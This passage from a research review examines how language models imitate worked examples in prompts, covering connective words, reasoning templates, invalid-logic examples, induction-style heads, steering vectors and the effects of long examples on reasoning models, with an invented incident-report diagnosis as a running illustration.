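Suppose that the answers average 22 words with short samples, 58 with long samples and 40 after the swap (invented numbers). The swap has reproduced half the difference, since $(40-22)/(58-22) = 0.5$. The opposite swap, which puts the short-sample value into the prompt with long samples, is just as important. If the answers stay at 58 words, the model does not need this direction to imitate length, even though the direction can control it. Swapping random directions should have little effect, and the name and remedy in the report should stay the same.

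The timing of the swap would help distinguish a length target from a running count. If a swap before the first word changes the length of the whole answer, the samples have probably set a target. If the change lasts only while the researcher keeps swapping at each new word, the direction more likely carries something that the model updates as it writes. Ablating the token induction heads in the same runs would test whether the model copies the ending from the samples. For tone, one prompt would have clipped samples and the other chatty ones, with no tone words in common. A judge would then score the answers.

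None of these studies ran the full experiment for length or tone. Merzouk and colleagues write that they would need activation patching or ablation to show that the model uses its estimate of remaining length, but they did neither, and their prompts contained no samples. Moon and colleagues changed the activity of length-related units, but their prompts described the length in words. The film review experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest, because it moved activity from prompts with samples to prompts without them. Repeating it without the words "positive" and "negative" would show whether the reviews alone can supply the vector. The experiment would also need to remove the vector from a prompt with samples and check whether the model stops imitating them.

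## Imitation of reasoning style

A chain-of-thought example is a sample output that includes the reasoning before the answer. In an illustration from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A standard example gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Prompts that simply ask for the steps later replaced such examples.

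Suppose the company wants a diagnosis at the top of each incident report. The billing sample might have this one:

> Diagnosis: The billing queue stopped at 14:02. The certificate expired at 14:00. So the queue could no longer connect. Was the disk full? No, it was half empty.

A good diagnosis of the mail outage would then be:

> Diagnosis: The mail relay stopped at 11:05. The update went in at 11:02. So the update probably broke the relay. Had the certificate expired? No, it was valid until March.

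The sample's style includes connective words such as "So" and the number and order of its steps: what failed, what changed just before, a conclusion and a check. In the check, the writer tries to rule out another cause, which is a habit of reasoning. If the model writes "it was half empty" about a disk that the employee's notes never mention, it has copied the content of a step from the sample, and the check is worthless.

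### Connective words

Copying explains connective words most easily of all the parts of the style, because they don't depend on the subject matter. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on maths word problems. The models had 8 to 27 billion parameters and no instruction training. Some prompts contained worked maths examples, and others contained worked examples of unrelated tasks, such as tracking a coin through several flips or judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A third kind had only the instruction "Let's think step by step".

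The models used far more structure words ("So", "Then", "Therefore") with either kind of example than with the instruction alone. They still did arithmetic on the question, even when the examples were about sport. The structure words seem to come from the examples, and the reasoning from training and the question.

Strict induction probably explains little of this, because "So", "Cause" and "Next" all usually follow a full stop, which does little to predict which of them comes next. A looser tendency to repeat words that keep appearing could explain more. The measure is also crude because it counts "The" as a structure word, so some of the increase may only mean that the examples led the models to write full sentences.

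*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the words in a model's reasoning with the words in its prompt, using nine datasets, four examples per prompt and six models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. Words for sequence or logic ("before", "therefore") and for actions ("add") matched the examples more often than the question. In the arithmetic tasks, numbers more often matched the question. The mail diagnosis would fit this pattern if it took "So" from the samples and "11:05" from the notes. But a match doesn't prove copying, because the model might have written "therefore" without the examples.

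### The template account

The same study proposes more broadly, based on these results, that worked examples act as a template that narrows what the model writes next. This template is looser than Cheng and Zhang's output template, which fixes the form of a short answer. Text that fits the looser template takes items from the question, applies an operation to them to get a new result, and then states the answer, as in "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5."

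The researchers counted how often the models' solutions to maths problems followed this pattern when the prompts contained examples from maths and other tasks. Prompts that produced more of the pattern also produced more right answers. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.92 in five models, and four were statistically significant. But a solution that contains an operation, a result and an answer is one the model has worked through, and such solutions are more often right, so the correlation would probably appear even if models had no template.

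A second measure was the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, entropy was lower with chain-of-thought examples than with standard ones, and lower for right answers than for wrong ones. The examples also made the words "answer is" more probable. An induction head would contribute to this increase if the examples end with those words.

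The third measure was the number of active neurons in the MLPs. On a set of multiple-choice maths questions, Llama-3.1-70B had about 790,000 active neurons on average with worked examples and about 820,000 with standard examples. The largest differences were in the last third of the layers, where worked examples lowered the count on open-ended tasks and raised it on tasks with fixed options.

Entropy and neuron counts are averages over the text the model writes, and the two kinds of prompt lead to different texts. One answer is mostly reasoning and the other is only a result, so the differences in these averages might come from the different words rather than a template. Yang and colleagues call this kind of evidence suggestive, and they didn't intervene on the model's activity.

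### Examples with bad logic

If a model copied the reasoning in its examples, bad reasoning should produce bad answers. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model that was then among the strongest available. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, leaving 39. The invalid one works out that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds the 35 they ate to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39. These are the results for some of the prompts on 800 maths problems:

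| Examples in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Valid reasoning with numbers unrelated to the question | 27.5% |
| Valid reasoning with the wording of the steps out of order | 25.8% |
| Reasoning with numbers and wording both unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

The model did almost as well when the examples contained invalid reasoning as when they contained valid reasoning. When it got the answer right, its own steps were nearly always sound, so it had not imitated the logic of the examples. Of the 196 problems it solved with only one of the two kinds of example, it solved 62 with the invalid kind. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired most of its reasoning ability in training and that the examples mainly elicit it. None of the changes to the examples made much difference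 to Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on worked solutions to the same kinds of task.

The model did imitate other faults. When the wording of the example steps was out of order, 14 of the 20 outputs the researchers checked had steps out of order too. When the numbers and wording of the example steps were unrelated to the example questions, 15 of 20 outputs had nothing to do with the question the model was answering. Many of these were about stock subjects such as "cats and dogs" or "passengers and buses", which the researchers suspect are common in the maths portion of the training data. If so, the model imitated the irrelevance of the examples without copying their subjects. Token-level copying can't explain that, so this is behavioural evidence for a more abstract representation of how the reasoning relates to the question.

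Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed the symbols in the examples. With Greek letters in place of the numbers, a 62-billion-parameter model solved 25.7% of maths problems, compared with 27.4% with ordinary examples and 10.1% with no reasoning in the examples. The model can't have copied the numbers it needed from Greek letters. Removing the symbols altogether eliminated the benefit of the reasoning, so the model seems to need some symbol in those positions, though which one hardly matters. The choice mattered more in a task about sport, where invented athletes and activities lowered the score from 93.7% to 79.7%.

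Both studies used few examples by today's standards. Yang and colleagues used up to 40. They kept the final answers correct but made the reasoning wrong, swapping plus with minus and times with divide in the maths examples and adding 30 days to each date in the date examples. The wrong reasoning made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model with four or five examples, but with 40 it roughly halved accuracy on both tasks, which have no fixed set of possible answers.

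This could mean that the model had begun to imitate the wrong operations, or that 40 false equations had confused it. Accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities, but counting how often the model wrote a minus sign where it should have added would come closer. Two badly reasoned incident reports in a prompt would probably do little harm to the logic of the mail diagnosis, but dozens might damage it.

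The study also tested examples with correct reasoning and wrong final answers. In the yes-or-no coin task, many such examples led the model to systematically give the opposite of the right answer. The model may have inferred a rule such as "reverse the answer", but copying could also explain the result. If the reversed examples contain "it will be tails up. So the answer is yes", a head that matches far enough back to include "tails" would promote "yes" at the same point in a new answer. A head that matches only the word "is" would find some matches followed by "yes" and others followed by "no".

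### Following the steps

The best causal evidence comes from Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*. They gave Llama-2-7B six worked examples and then a puzzle it couldn't solve from memory, because the creatures in it were invented. In one puzzle, the model is told that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and has to decide whether Max is bright. Its reasoning should begin "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a tumpus."

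The researchers divided the reasoning into ten predictions. In some, the model chooses which fact to use next. In others, it copies a fact from the puzzle or infers a new one. Strict induction can copy "Lempuses are tumpuses" but fails to infer "Max is a tumpus", because after "Max is a" it would promote "lempus" again.

Dutta and colleagues scored each of the model's 1,024 heads for its part in the inference. They then used the scores to ablate between 475 and 663 heads, depending on the prediction, and the model kept 88–100% of its accuracy. The remaining heads were also enough for the copying and the choices. The researchers conclude that circuits similar to induction heads do all three jobs. On their account, heads in the early layers move information between related words, so that "tumpus" also carries information about "lempus", and later heads can then match and copy. Copying can therefore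 be part of an inference, provided that something else has first linked the facts.

We can learn less about style from the ablations. The remaining circuit was large, with about half the heads. The researchers also tested each prediction separately, with the correct earlier steps already in the prompt, so the model could not skip or misplace a step.

Their analysis of attention bears more directly on imitation. While the model wrote a given step, it attended more to the same step in the worked examples, as one would expect if it used the examples to track its position. Blocking that attention would show whether the order of the steps depends on it, but they did not try this.

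The researchers also traced where the heads that write the answer get it from. Some paths led to the puzzle, some to the reasoning the model had already written, and some to the worked examples, where the same invented word could appear in a different role. Paths to the examples became less common as the reasoning went on. If this holds for incident reports, the model is most likely to copy a wrong fact from the samples when it starts the diagnosis, before it has written anything of its own.

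When steps are numbered, the model may not need to find its place in the examples. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an "iteration head" that attends to "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". This is counting rather than copying, since the head attends to one number and the model writes the next.

### Long examples and the habit of checking

The number of steps also carries over to some extent. Yang and colleagues collected long solutions from three models trained to reason at length before answering, and used them as examples for models without that training. These are the results on school maths problems for two instruction-trained models:

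| Source of the examples | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Qwen2.5-32B: tokens | Qwen2.5-32B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solutions by people | 114 | 77% | 117 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 377 | 82% | 401 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 383 | 79% | 681 | 89% |
| QwQ-32B | 702 | 62% | 893 | 85% |

Long examples always made the answers longer but did not always improve them. The researchers suggest that each model has a best length for a given difficulty, and that the 8-billion-parameter model had passed it at 702 tokens. They raise another possibility in their limitations section. The software always picked the most likely token, and with long examples the models often fell into endless repetition. These loops raise the average length and prevent a correct answer, so part of the result for the third set may come from the self-reinforcement described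 earlier rather than from too much reasoning.

After checking the outputs, the researchers report that the models also imitated the reflecting, looking back and summarising in the long examples. They don't count how often this happens, and the words that signal these habits are easy to copy. *When2Think* (2026) describes a common way of dividing long reasoning into lines of thought, which treats "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs that the model has changed direction. But a model can write "Wait" because the examples contain it and then carry on in the same direction.

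The mail diagnosis allows a stricter test. Suppose the notes also show that the certificate expired at 11:04, a minute before the relay stopped. If the model really checks the notes, its answer should mention the expiry and be less confident that the update was to blame. If it writes "Had the certificate expired? No", it has imitated the wording of a check without checking anything.

Some models check their work much more often than others without being shown an example. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared 100 reasoning chains by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with 100 answers by GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 tended to try several approaches, express uncertainty, test its ideas on examples and go back to earlier steps, while GPT-4o followed a more linear path. An example that contains a check could therefore trigger an existing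 habit in one model but have to teach it to another, and the imitated text might look the same in both cases.

### Vectors for a mode of reasoning

If a model represents a mode of reasoning apart from particular words, researchers should be able to move it between prompts. *CoT Vectors* (2025) extracts such a vector by giving a model the same question and answer with and without written reasoning in between:

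$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left(\alpha^{(l)}_{\text{CoT}}(a) - \alpha^{(l)}_{\text{Non-CoT}}(a)\right)$$

Here $\alpha^{(l)}(a)$ is the activity at layer $l$ on answer token $a$, and $|A|$ is the number of answer tokens. The researchers average this difference over many questions to get a single vector, which they add to the model's activity on new questions. Because they record activity only at the answer tokens, the vector captures the reasoning's effect on the answer, but not necessarily how the steps were worded or ordered.

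Other methods compute a vector from the difference between two instructions. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) compares prompts that include "Let's think step by step" with prompts that ask for a direct answer, and scales the resulting vector to adjust how deliberately the model reasons. *Viscot-steer* (2026) uses a model that can zoom in on parts of an image. For the same image and question, one prompt asks for both reasoning and zooming, a second forbids reasoning, and a third forbids zooming. Subtraction gives separate vectors for reasoning and zooming.

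These vectors make it plausible that a model has something like a reasoning mode, but they are poor evidence that examples act through it. The vectors in the last two studies come from instructions, as persona vectors do, and Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples rely largely on different attention heads. Steering also doesn't always work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adapted a steering method that had made models more truthful, but found that it could not switch a model from one type of reasoning behaviour to another.

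A vector for the habit in the incident reports would have to come from samples that differ only in whether the diagnosis includes a check. Adding the vector while the model processes a prompt without samples should then produce checks that fit the new fault, such as a question about the mail relay's certificate.

### Examples for models that already reason

Many current assistants are trained to reason at length, and worked examples can make them reason less well. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai et al., 2025) tested three such models on difficult science questions. The examples were either concise solutions written by people or long "explanatory" solutions in which a reasoning model explored several approaches and checked its work. Another language model divided each answer into steps and judged which steps support or contradict later ones. The branching ratio is the share of steps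 with more than one such link to later steps.

| Examples | Llama-8B: correct | Llama-8B: branching | Qwen3-32B: correct | Qwen3-32B: branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 0.56 | 56.2% | 0.84 |
| Concise | 41.2% | 0.25 | 53.7% | 0.53 |
| Explanatory | 32.7% | 0.24 | 50.1% | 0.28 |

Xiong and colleagues think that the models mimic the structure of the examples, which limits their own exploration. This fits the results for the concise examples, which were short and linear, but not those for the explanatory ones. A model that imitated the exploring and checking in the explanatory examples should have branched more than it did after concise examples. It branched less, although its answers had nearly as many steps as without examples (18.0 compared with 19.0 in Qwen3-32B). The examples seem to have disrupted the model's trained reasoning habits without leading it to adopt the reasoning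 they showed. However, another model judged the links used to calculate the branching ratio, so the size of the fall in branching is less certain than the fall in accuracy.

Unwanted copying may account for some of the lost accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when an example and a question share a lot of wording, reasoning models often treat them as equivalent and copy intermediate steps or even the conclusion. In the paper's illustration, both concern the digits 1 to 8. The example splits the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The question is about divisibility by 22, but the model reuses the split and concludes that the digits in odd and even positions both sum to 18.

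The illustration is weaker than it looks, because the model's conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits sum to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even, and divisibility by 11 requires it to be a multiple of 11. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits sum to at least 10, which leaves only a difference of 0. The error was therefore in how the model reached the conclusion, and a test that scored only this step would have missed it. The same study also describes the opposite failure, in which the model doesn't apply a useful method from an example.

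Worked examples sometimes help reasoning models. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters got better at geometry, number theory and detective stories as the number of examples grew. The researchers chose these models partly because they improved with more examples, so the result is not evidence of how common such improvement is. They also used the reasoning supplied with each dataset, because a model's own reasoning can be wrong or poor and can reduce performance. A model wrote the explanatory examples that Xiong and colleagues used, which may be one reason those examples did more harm than the concise solutions written by people.
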